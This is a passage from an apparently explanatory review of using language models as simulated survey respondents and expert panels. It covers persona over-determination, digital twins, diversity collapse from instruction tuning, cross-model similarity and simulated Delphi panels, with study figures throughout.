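The models relied heavily on traits whose meaning was close to the question. On personal responsibility for climate change, caring about nature accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but only 25% in people's. Country predicted people's answers better. In an extreme case, whether children should learn obedience, the persona produced variation of 1.22 in the models' answers, on a scale where the total variation among real people is 1.00. In GPT-5-mini, two-thirds of the variation produced by the persona came from one trait, how much the person values following rules.

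On other questions, a large majority of the simulated respondents gave the same answer. For example, 89% of GPT-5-mini's respondents and 80% of Gemini's said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33% of the real participants. A fifth of the real participants said they were not at all interested, but only about one in a thousand simulated respondents did. On average, Gemini's mean answers differed from the real participants' by 0.44 human standard deviations, and GPT-5-mini's by 0.50.

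### The average answer for a profile

Suppose a hundred women share the profile of the Polish woman above. When asked to rate their responsibility for climate change from 0 to 10, some say 2, many say 5 or 6, and a few say 10. The average is 5.5, which is the *conditional mean*, the expected answer given the profile. A survey that reaches one of these women records her own answer, which could be 2 or 10. Suchecki and Florès argue that a model tends to answer close to 5.5 every time.

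The researchers used other participants' answers to estimate each participant's conditional mean, which is the typical answer for someone with that profile. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with this estimate and GPT-5-mini's had 0.55, compared with 0.44 for real people's own answers. Simulated answers therefore match the typical answer for a profile more closely than real people's answers do, but they match the actual person's answers much less closely (0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini).

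If a simulated answer carried no information about a participant beyond the conditional mean, its correlation with that participant's answer would be the product of the other two correlations. That product averages 0.26 for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini across the questions, only slightly below the observed values. So the simulated answers contain almost nothing about the individual beyond the conditional mean. No method could have extracted much more from these personas, though. Even the regression, which was fitted to human answers, reached only 0.44.

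However, the conditional mean explains only part of the over-determination. If a model always gave the conditional mean, its explained variance would be about 0.2, because the averages differ only that much from profile to profile. Gemini's figure is three times as high. The results for individual questions imply that only about half of the persona-driven variation in Gemini, and about two-fifths in GPT-5-mini, follows the human averages. The rest consists of differences between profiles that the real people don't show.

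The comparison of distances is also weaker evidence for the models than it first seems, because giving everyone the same overall average answer would score better than either model. Those answers would have a mean squared distance from the conditional mean of about 0.2. After a correction for each question's overall shift, the models' distances were 0.59 and 0.43, and the distance for real people was 0.81.

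### Withholding the dominant traits

The regression shows which traits are associated with which answers, but not whether the model depends on them. To test this, Suchecki and Florès withheld from 1,000 personas the three traits that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. For life satisfaction, these were how the person felt about their income, their health and their main activity. One version of the prompt deleted the lines for these traits. Another kept the lines but gave each value as "not recorded", to check whether any effect came only from shortening the prompt.

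Explained variance fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with the lines deleted and to 0.219 with the values unrecorded. When the lines were deleted, 53% of the answers changed. Some of that is chance, since about 30% of answers differ between two identical calls, but the rest shows that the model depends on these traits.

The simulated respondents also became more alike. On average, the most common answer to a question made up 45% of responses with the full persona and 55% after the deletion. The remaining 28 traits made up for only about a fifth of the lost variance. In an earlier run that withheld only the strongest trait, the second strongest became the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. Suchecki and Florès stress that nothing in the output revealed that information was missing, but their prompt required one of the listed options with no explanation, which left little room to express doubt.

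### How much a longer biography helps

A natural remedy is to tell the model more about each person. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, on subjects from personality to spending. Researchers call this kind of simulated individual a *digital twin*. The participants and their twins then answered the same questions in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes.

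Accuracy here is one minus the distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the scale's range. A twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who give higher answers than other people have twins that give higher answers than other twins.

| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
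| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The empty persona, a no-persona baseline, gives almost 90% of the full twins' improvement over random answers. Accuracy does not differ significantly between the full record and the 14 demographic facts (p = 0.37), but the full record improves the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might give 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full twins' answers put the two people in the right order.

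The twins' answers were also closer to the model's default than to those of the people they simulated. On a scale from 0 to 1, a full twin's answers differed by an average of 0.252 from its human's answers, 0.175 from the empty persona's and 0.132 from the demographic persona's. The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error of a survey of about ten people.

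Biographies contributed far more in *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which simulated 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, and tested the simulations on 183 questions withheld from the personas. The open-weight model Qwen 3 had an accuracy of about 0.65 with an empty persona, 0.706 with basic demographics, and 0.762 with all 728 further answers added. The full persona improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points over the empty one, compared with 1.4 in the study by Peng and colleagues.

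The choice of questions is probably a large part of the explanation. Peng and colleagues used new studies, often with material that participants had never seen. Kinzinger and Hartmann split one survey's questions at random, so the persona might include answers to questions closely related to a withheld one. Fewer than 4% of the withheld questions were about attitudes, values or personality. Many of the others concerned migration, housing or work, where one fact about a person often implies another. For example, a person's arrival date and citizenship reveal a lot about their residence status. A long biography is much more useful when it contains evidence about the answer than when it only makes the character more detailed.

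Interviews may offer that kind of evidence for attitudes too. In an earlier study that Kinzinger and Hartmann describe, Park and colleagues gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews. The model predicted participants' answers to questions from a general social survey 83% as accurately as the participants reproduced those answers two weeks later. Personas based on demographics alone reached 74%.

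### What a country label contributes

Wang tested how well silicon sampling reproduces differences between countries, using 42 questions and 30 countries from the same European survey. For each question, Wang correlated the simulated country averages with the real ones. When the persona included only gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and the name alone produced the same median. A full profile of 20 variables, including education, income and political orientation, lowered it to 0.44.

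So most of the apparent success came from one word, and a detailed description of each respondent added nothing to the ranking of countries. Wang also gave personas the wrong country. On questions whose numbered scale ran in the same direction as the wording, this reduced the correlation with the respondents' real country to 0.34, below the 0.40 for the same profile with no country name, so the label affects the answers through the country it names. (On many questions with a reversed scale, the model ranked the countries backwards, an effect of wording that mostly disappeared when the prompt described both ends of the scale.)

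A simple average of neighboring countries' survey results, which uses no language model, had a correlation of 0.55. Its typical error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model. Unlike the model, the average requires survey data from the neighbors. Within countries, the simulated answers were almost unrelated to those of the matched individuals. The median correlation was at most 0.03, compared with 0.21 for a regression on five demographic facts.

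These individual results are much worse than the correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 that Suchecki and Florès found. Suchecki and Florès included 21 personal values in their personas, which Wang did not, and their correlations partly reflect differences between countries, which a comparison within countries removes. Wang's models were also tiny by current standards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of what a leading model could do.

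### National opinion and the 2026 Senate races

Digital twins also estimated public opinion poorly when the Pew Research Center compared AI-generated answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* that the twins were especially prone to error for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In their chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, they add that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Suchecki and Florès note that Pew found similar match rates at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

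All of these tests concern existing opinions. Verasight instead used simulated voters to forecast 14 competitive Senate elections in November 2026, which makes its study the closest to a forecasting panel. The company sells surveys of real people, which gives it an interest in the result. But it fixed the forecasts five weeks before the vote, so the model could not have seen the outcomes in training.

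For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a detailed population model adjusted to the 2024 election results and recent figures on party identification. GPT-6 Sol then estimated how each persona would vote. The simulation's estimates of the margin between the two parties had a root-mean-square error of 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for polling averages from the same date. The simulation correctly predicted 9 of the 14 winners, and the polls predicted 10.

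With only 14 races, calling one more winner correctly means little. Much of the difference in error also comes from an average lean toward Republicans, which was 5.7 points in the simulated forecasts and 3.8 in the polls. Removing each method's average lean leaves errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.2 for the polls. That is respectable for a method that interviewed nobody, though its population model used data from real votes and surveys. The comparison with polls doesn't show whether the personas helped. Testing that would require asking the same language model directly for each state's margin, with the same background data.

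Verasight's simulated voters mostly matched the direction of real demographic divides but understated their size, whereas Pew found that simulated responses exaggerated the divides. Suchecki and Florès's results suggest that both can happen, depending on the question. In Gemini's answers, differences between profiles were twice their real size for trust in other people, but only about a quarter of their real size for political interest.

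### The case for simulated respondents

Silicon samples often recover rankings, such as which product idea customers will like best. Many users, including companies choosing among such ideas, don't need accurate predictions for individuals. Suchecki and Florès cite a collaboration between PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive that compared simulated and real customers in 57 surveys of personal-care products. The simulated customers reproduced the ranking of products by purchase intent about 90% as well as repeating the human surveys would. Ku and colleagues cite a study of 70 experiments in which the effects simulated by GPT-4 had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the actual effects.

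Other prediction methods can also produce low variance. Ku and colleagues gave three language models Taiwanese survey participants' answers to 28 questions, some demographic facts, and the overall distribution of answers, and had them predict 14 other answers. They compared the models with a random forest, a standard statistical method, trained on about 960 other participants. The standard deviation of the forest's predictions was 0.72 times that of the real answers, compared with 0.67 to 0.85 times for the language models. The forest predicted 58% of answers exactly, and the best language model predicted 52%. Always choosing the most common answer would have been right 47% of the time.

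A good predictor's answers should vary less than people's real answers. If a profile explains a fifth of the variance in people's answers, the best guesses for different profiles will have only a fifth of that variance. Guesses that varied as much as the real answers would be less accurate. The criticism that simulated answers are too uniform therefore applies when an analyst treats them as a sample of people, for instance to estimate how divided the public is, but it matters less when the analyst wants the best guess for each profile.

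Matching the spread of answers to each question would not be enough to make a sample realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared complete sets of answers to 100 questions. For each real person, they measured the distance to the most similar simulated one and scaled it so that another sample of real people would score about 1. On an American survey of values, six language models scored from 1.20 to 1.28. Drawing each answer at random from the human distribution for that question, ignoring which answers go together, scored 1.16. None of the models in the main test reproduced the range of real people as well as this random method, although it is a demanding baseline because it had access to the human answers and the models did not.

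### What carries over to expert panels

In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a blog post on silicon sampling, the computer scientist Recht (2026) distinguishes measurement from forecasting. Estimating the share of people who would vote for a candidate today means measuring something hard to pin down. The number of ballots cast is a fact, which anyone can forecast by any method without talking to voters. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic disputes are mostly about measurement.

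Some of the objections to simulated survey respondents don't apply to a forecasting panel. A simulated attitude is wrong if it differs from the real person's, but an inflation forecast is judged against actual inflation, whatever the real economist would have said. Lacking people's quirks and careless mistakes is therefore an advantage in forecasting. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, where the humans made errors. They list this as a distortion, which it is for a survey.

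The individual differences that a profile leaves out may still matter more for experts than for the public. In a public survey, much of this variation comes from mood and chance. Among economists, it also comes from individual knowledge, such as what one of them learned from a manufacturer last week or noticed in a data series that the others ignore. Human panels gain from pooling such knowledge. A persona describes the kind of person who would have this knowledge but doesn't supply it, so the simulated answer is based on what the model associates with that kind of person.

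The problem of shared errors applies directly to simulated expert panels. The models made nearly every simulated respondent interested in politics, whatever the persona. Similarly, a model that expects inflation to fall faster than it will could shift all its simulated economists' forecasts in the same direction, and averaging them would not remove the error.

Personas probably create disagreement in expert panels in the same way, although these studies did not test experts. If a model relies on the trait closest in meaning to the question, a persona "worried about inflation" will tend to favor higher interest rates, and the panel's split will reflect how many such personas the analyst wrote. Verasight could draw its simulated voters in realistic proportions because census and election data show who lives in a state and how it voted. There are no comparable data on how many hawkish and dovish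 economists a panel should contain, and the inflation rate does not depend on a vote among them. The experiment with withheld traits suggests that panelists will become more alike if the analyst avoids traits closely related to the question, as Iadisernia and Camassa did with their neutral biographies.

Policy panels are closer to opinion surveys than to forecasts, since their recommendations express judgments about what matters. The survey findings therefore apply to such panels with little adjustment, except that there are usually no real answers to check against. Only the real participants' answers showed that GPT-5-mini had overstated Europeans' interest in politics. If simulated experts agree on a policy at the same 89% rate, an analyst cannot check that figure unless somebody also asks real experts.

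## Why differently prompted panelists give similar answers

In a typical round of the European inflation study, at least half of the simulated economists gave the same number. This is an example of *diversity collapse*, in which differently prompted panelists give answers far more alike than those of the people they represent. It comes partly from how a language model turns a prompt into an answer, and partly from the training that makes the model a helpful assistant.

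### From persona to answer

A model reads the whole prompt, persona included, and gives every possible next word a score. The software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one word at random. For two answers whose scores differ by *g*, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one are

$$\text{odds} = e^{g/T}$$

where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the draws more varied when the user raises it. A common setting is 1, and OpenAI's programming interface allows at most 2.

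Suppose 60 of 100 real economists would advise a central bank to hold interest rates and 40 would advise a cut. A model correctly answers 60/40 when asked how economists are divided. But when it answers as one economist at a time, its score for "hold" is 10 points higher than its score for "cut". At a temperature of 1, the odds of "hold" over "cut" are about 22,000 to 1, so a panel of 100 will almost certainly be unanimous. Even at a temperature of 2, the odds are 148 to 1, which gives fewer than one "cut" per hundred calls on average. Matching the real split would take a temperature of about 25.

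A persona shifts these scores, but it changes the answer only if the shift is larger than the gap. A biography that mentions research on trade might move the scores by 2 points, which still leaves odds of about 3,000 to 1. One that describes a lifelong advocate of low rates might move them by 15 and produce "cut" in every call. This would explain why most of a persona can have little effect on a model's answer while one relevant trait determines it, as in the over-determined survey responses.

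The majority verdict is "hold" in either case, so an analyst who wants only the verdict loses nothing. But treating unanimity as certainty does harm. If central banks in this position hold rates 60% of the time, a forecast of 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.40, which is worse than the 0.24 for a forecast of 60%.

### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (July 2026), Jang, Kim and Lee gave GPT-4o a target distribution, asked for one draw per call, and made 200 calls for each target. The model gave 200 identical answers to a 70/30 target, which was typical. On five uneven targets, it gave the same answer in at least 98% of calls. One target called for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. The model avoided 2, 3 and 4, but it answered 1 every time.

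Jang and colleagues measured the error with *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match. This distance is 0.40 in the interest-rate example. Across five tasks, it averaged 0.52 when the model drew one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution in one call.

The next experiment used 100 questions from Pew surveys, each with five answer options. When a question was repeated 50 times with the same persona, 57% of the persona-question pairs checked produced the same answer every time. The table below compares four ways of estimating the real distribution of answers.

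| Method | Calls per question | Distance from the real survey |
|---|---|---|
| 100 personas with six demographic traits | 100 | 0.46 |
| Personas copied from people who answered the question | 100 | 0.48 |
| The first 100 personas, with varied wording and order of options | 100 | 0.36 |
| One request for the distribution, without personas | 1 | 0.22 |

A single call without personas was more than twice as accurate as a hundred calls with them. It was still more accurate on the 25 questions where its description was worst (0.34 against 0.49), so the model's poor knowledge of a question is no reason to prefer personas.

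One prompt told the model to reason step by step by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and then choosing the option whose range contained it. For a 70/30 target, any number up to 0.70 means the first option. The numbers the model wrote averaged 0.46 and all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so it chose the first option every time. On two other tasks, the model usually wrote a number and then gave an answer that did not match it. The average error with this procedure was 0.48, barely better than with no reasoning. The procedure needs a source of random numbers, which the model lacks. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of calls.

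GPT-4o dates from 2024, and results for newer models vary. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 every time, while GPT-5.4 returned 59 different numbers. GPT-5.4 came close to a 70/30 split, choosing the majority option in 77% of calls, but it was far from a 50/30/20 split, giving one answer in 94.5% of calls.

### A newer model as Singaporean respondents

GPT-5.4's greater randomness did not make its answers a realistic survey sample. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026), the model answered 27 questions on immigration and ethics in the roles of 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey, each described by 14 demographic traits and simulated 30 times. The study compared a "slow" method, which made a fresh call for each question or small group of questions, with a "fast" one, which put the whole questionnaire in one call.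 Both methods simulated one person at a time.

On average, the slow samples kept 24% of the human standard deviation and the fast ones 23%. An item that keeps 24% of the standard deviation keeps only about 6% of the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Eight items had no spread in either sample. Some of these concerned acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as terrorism, but on others real people clearly disagreed. Every simulated respondent answered 1 on a scale from 1 to 10 when asked whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits one isn't entitled to, while human answers averaged 2.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2.

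The averages looked much better than the spread, missing the human averages by about 0.4 standard deviations. The spread also depended on the topic. The slow sample, which put each question in a separate call, kept 70% of the human spread on homosexuality, which Lam and colleagues call the one moral issue that still divides the country. The fast method was about as faithful, took 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20, and cost half as much, so an analyst who wants more varied panelists gains little from separate calls.

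### How training narrows the answers

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Experimental evidence indicates that this second phase narrows the answers. Jang and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in three model families. The average distance from the requested distribution rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. In OLMo-2, whose developers release a model after every stage of training, the distance rose at each stage, from 0.24 to 0.44 overall.

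More training alone does not have this effect, since a Qwen model with extra training on computer code but no instruction tuning did slightly better than the base model. Jang and colleagues also added the instruction-tuning changes to the base models' weights in steps, and the error generally grew with the size of the step. This is good evidence that instruction tuning causes much of the collapse, though only in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Instruction tuning isn't the only cause, because the base models already sampled poorly from the harder targets.

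The reason instruction tuning has this effect is less certain. A prominent explanation is that the people who rate answers systematically favor familiar text. In preference training, these raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones they choose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue for this explanation in *Verbalized Sampling*. They call the raters' tendency *typicality bias* and report evidence of it in preference datasets.

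A short calculation shows how a mild bias could have a large effect. Preference training usually rewards well-liked answers and penalizes drift from the original model. Let β be the strength of that penalty. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters give each a bonus of α times the logarithm of its original probability. The best solution for the trained model is then

$$p_{\text{trained}} \propto p_{\text{original}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

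With an exponent of 5, a 60/40 split becomes 88/12. With an exponent of 10, it becomes 98/2.

Other explanations don't depend on a bias toward familiar text. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse in variety to the goal of maximizing average reward. If "hold" earns a reward of 0.6 and "cut" earns 0.4, a model that maximizes its average reward should always answer "hold". On this account, the penalty for drift counteracts the collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the collapse to the penalty, which it argues gives majority opinions too much weight, and reports that a modified penalty produces more varied text.

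Researchers also disagree about which stage of training makes answers less varied. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), one earlier study found that supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates example answers, preserves diversity and that preference training reduces it. In OLMo-2, however, supervised fine-tuning already increased the error. Mistral's collapse is also hard to attribute to raters' preferences, because its public description mentions no preference training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the most damaging stage differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the target on some datasets.

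Direct tests support the claim that instruction tuning narrows the range of a model's answers, and there is some evidence that raters favor familiar text. The claim that this bias makes simulated experts agree is still a conjecture. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether their preference data was corrected for familiarity, then run the same panel on both.

### Similarity between models

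Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, give reasons to doubt that collapse comes from the quirks of one model and that a panel could avoid it by using several. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and presented detailed results for 25 models. To compare answers, they converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed the *cosine similarity* of each pair, which is 1 for identical texts and usually near 0 for unrelated ones.

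Jiang and colleagues found that a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In one example, two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word. They warn that combining models may not bring real diversity if the models' training overlaps.

Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary, which raises these similarity figures. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured how much. Answers to unrelated requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of same-model pairs in the original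 study, even though that study used settings meant to increase variety. The models' convergence is therefore real, but smaller than the raw similarities suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues also reexamined the original paper's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two main groups of answers, in which time is a river or a weaver. In new data from 15 models, 80.5% of answers used the river, and the rest used dozens of other images. Answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tested. The river is an ancient human metaphor, so only a comparison with people can show whether the models repeat it too often.

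In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), models' answers were more alike than human answers in every language tested except Basque. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett also found models' answers more alike than human answers on standard creativity tests, even after allowing for differences in the structure of the answers. These results concern creative and open-ended writing, so they don't show how closely different models agree on a forecast.

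### Evidence that personas widen the range of opinions

The best evidence that panels widen the range of considerations comes from Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, published in July. Yao put 100 open-ended questions to seven models, on subjects from capitalism to AI-generated art. A language model then broke the answers down into single opinions, and Yao compared their embeddings with four main measures:

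- *Mean pairwise distance* is the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all pairs of opinions. It shows how far apart the opinions are.
- *Cluster count* is the number of groups left after software merges opinions with an average similarity of at least 0.65. It approximates the number of different points raised.
- The *Vendi score* is an effective number of distinct opinions. Two identical opinions count as 1, two unrelated ones as 2, and two with a similarity of 0.65 as about 1.6.
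- The *unique cluster ratio* is the share of groups in one set of answers that have no close match in another.

Each panel gave 20 separate answers per question, either with no persona or as 20 people described in increasing detail. More opinions produce more clusters, so Yao also counted clusters in random subsets of equal size. The table shows Yao's results averaged over the seven models.

| Persona | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters among equal numbers of opinions |
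|---|---|---|
| None | 0.599 | 76 |
| Occupation only | 0.659 | 105 |
| Name, age, race, gender and location added | 0.652 | 99 |
| Education, income, religion, politics and family status added | 0.655 | 102 |
| Life story of about 150 words added | 0.672 | 105 |

One sentence, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", produced about 80% of the total gain in distance. Further details added little, and on three models the first set of demographic details clearly reduced variety. Yao suggests that an occupation brings up a wide range of associations, whereas extra details push the model toward a stereotype, but the experiment did not test this.

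The gain from occupations appeared on all seven models and in every random subset of 50 questions that Yao checked. It also held against a no-persona baseline with the same number of calls, which is the most important comparison for a panel. Without personas, the models wrote longer lists of opinions, but more of the opinions overlapped. Across all 20 answers, the panels with occupations raised about 132 different points per question, 19% more than the baseline's 111. By this count, two of the seven models did slightly better without personas.

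Adding more personas increased the variety of answers more than adding detail to each persona did. Yao split the 20 personas into four groups of five and found that between 59% and 82% of the clusters in one group had no match in another. Two random halves of the no-persona answers differed by about 30%, a rough measure of noise. This comparison probably overstates the personas' effect somewhat, because groups of five produce fewer opinions than those halves did, and small samples overlap less by chance. Raising the temperature or telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had at most a negligible effect.

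Follow-up questions provide some of the benefit of personas. Yao had models answer a question, then asked twice for further thoughts. Across the six models tested with both methods, this raised the mean pairwise distance between answers by an average of about four-fifths as much as assigning occupations did. An analyst who wants a longer list of considerations should try follow-up questions before writing biographies.

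Yao measured which opinions appear, not whether they are true or how many people hold them, so these results don't show that the answers are more accurate. Yao also notes that implausible or off-topic opinions could score well on these measures. Most of the personas were ordinary members of the public, although giving a persona an occupation is similar to giving a panelist an expert role.

Yao's results are compatible with the collapse in surveys because the tasks differ. A survey answer is a single choice, and a persona changes it only if its influence exceeds the gap between the top two options. A long answer contains hundreds of word choices, and a persona can influence many of them without changing the verdict. For example, a simulated banker and a simulated trade unionist may both recommend holding interest rates steady but give different reasons. A panel's reasons are therefore likely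 to be more useful than its vote count.

### Remedies for low variety

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for the whole distribution, such as what share of economists would forecast inflation below 1.5%, between 1.5% and 2%, and so on. Zhang and colleagues recommend a version of this method, and Jang and colleagues found that it matched real surveys about as well as their own method did (a distance of 0.23, against 0.22 for theirs). The exact format may not matter much, since *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for a distribution produces about as many different answers as simply asking the model to list them all.

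When a model describes a distribution of opinions, it draws on what it has learned about people's opinions, and nobody can check the result without a real survey. The share of people who expect an outcome also isn't the probability of that outcome. If 60% of economists expect a rate cut, the chance of a cut may be much higher or lower than 60%.

Some uses, such as a discussion among the panelists, need a separate answer from each one. For these, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona from call to call. This reduced the distance to the real surveys from 0.46 to 0.36, while random changes to spaces and punctuation had no effect. The differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise. But the method works because the order of the options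 can change a panelist's answer, which is a reason to distrust the original answers too.

More varied wording does not always mean more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the prompt in several ways, including telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Embedding-based measures of diversity rose sharply and the most common idea became less dominant, but the effective number of ideas only went from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

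Panels that use several underlying models give more varied answers than panels that repeat one. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models. The estimates in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study also varied more between models than between personas. Different models may still make the same mistakes, so their disagreement is only a rough sign of independence.

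A second model may add information that rewording the prompt cannot, because it has different weights. Giving panelists different evidence also adds information. In an inflation panel, one panelist could receive data on wage settlements, another energy prices, and a third a survey of bank lending. Their forecasts would then differ for reasons relevant to inflation.

An average of the panelists' forecasts always lies between the lowest and the highest, but if all three documents independently point to higher inflation, the best forecast may be above all three. A fair comparison is still with one prompt without personas, but that prompt must contain all three documents.

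## What discussion between panelists adds

Discussion can combine information when panelists have read different documents. In most simulated panels, however, every panelist has the same briefing and runs on the same model, so none has information the others lack. Discussion could still help if one panelist notices a point the others missed and explains it well. It could also do harm if panelists just move toward the majority view.

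### A simulated Delphi study, round by round

In the procedure that Lorenz and Fritz call Scalable Delphi, panelist *j* gives this estimate in round *r*:

$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)} = M(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)})$$

*M* is the underlying model, *Q* the quantity to estimate, *E* the evidence, and π the persona. *F* is the feedback from the previous round, so it is empty in the first round.

The five panelists first write separate estimates, each with a plausible range and a rationale. A language model acting as mediator reads these answers without names and summarizes them. The summary includes statistics such as the lowest, mean and highest estimates, the arguments for higher and lower values, and the points on which panelists agree, but it doesn't recommend a number. Each panelist then reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate, with a brief justification. The panel's answer is the mean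 of the final estimates, or the median where a few very large answers would distort the mean.

The feedback is the only part of the formula that can carry an insight from one panelist to another. All five panelists receive the same feedback, so after the first round they share one more input, which includes a mean they can move toward.

### The strongest case for simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz provide the best evidence that such panels produce good estimates. They used BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, three benchmarks that measure how often AI agents complete cybersecurity tasks. They hid one result at a time, showed the panel the remaining results with short descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing success rate. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared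 with 12.3 to 20.0 points for guessing the mean of the other results.

Memorization is an unlikely explanation. Two of the benchmarks came out after both models' training data ended. An early version of the third, Cybench, came out earlier, so the researchers asked the models to recall its results without any context. The models' recall errors were about three to four times as large as the panels'.

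As on CyberGym, the estimates for the other two benchmarks depended heavily on the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld these, the average correlation within a type of task fell to 0.30 on BountyBench and −0.22 on Cybench. The negative value doesn't mean that the panel mistook strong agents for weak ones, because guessing near the average of the visible agents can also produce a negative correlation. That average leaves out the hidden agent's own result, so it is slightly lower when the hidden agent is strong.

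The BountyBench correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 make the panels look somewhat better than they are. Agents patch flaws far more often than they detect them, and predicting that difference raises a panel's correlation. Within a single type of task, the correlation was 0.71.

The benchmark panels answered in one round, without a mediator, so these results don't measure the effect of discussion, though they are very informative about the models. The benchmark also didn't include a run without personas, so the models' general knowledge of AI agents could account for all of the accuracy.

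Three comparisons with human experts used the full two-round procedure, and the panels agreed with the humans on most quantities. Agreement was weakest for open-ended counts and distant dates. In the ransomware study, the human experts' median estimate of the number of attackers with access to the most capable AI was 30, compared with 27 for the GPT-5.1 panel and 175 for the Opus panel. In a study of melting ice sheets, both panels' median estimates of sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming were about 65 millimeters, roughly half the human figure of 120.

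A single model may be able to match experts' conclusions without any discussion. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only respondent. They tested it against six published expert consensus documents, on subjects such as insomnia and low back pain, giving it only public evidence that predated each document. Gemini reproduced 95% of the experts' conclusions. It may still have learned about those conclusions in training, so the figure may be too high.

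### What the personas contributed

In the ransomware study, the mediator's summary reduced the difference between personas on the same model from 2.4 percentage points to 0.5, so by the end of the study it hardly mattered which expert the model was playing.

The difference between models given the same persona hardly changed, falling from 4.8 points to 4.4. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the choice of model is the larger source of variation, which is right for their setup. But the GPT-5.1 and Opus panels ran separately, and neither received the other's summary, so the remaining 4.4-point gap doesn't show that differences between models persist when the models discuss the question with each other.

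In the malware study, the researchers also replaced their five security specialists with five identical superforecasters, whose prompts emphasized careful probabilistic reasoning over knowledge of security. This changed the panel's estimates by an average of 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 points on Opus, much less than the 16.6 points between the study's two human panels. The five specialist biographies therefore reproduced little of what makes two groups of human experts differ. The superforecasters were still personas, so this comparison doesn't show what the model would have answered without one. It also doesn't show which panel was more accurate, because there is no true value to compare the estimates with.

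### How the wording of one question moved the panel

The ambiguous ransom question from the ransomware study shows that the figure panelists start from can change a panel's estimates even when personas do not. Panelists could start from the average payment of $550,000 or from $165,000, the average when victims who refuse to pay are included. The table gives the first-round estimates for the least capable AI system, in thousands of dollars. The human median was 550.

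| Persona | GPT-5.1, original wording | GPT-5.1, clarified | Opus 4.1, original wording | Opus 4.1, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive security specialist | 560 | 550 | 575 | 565 |
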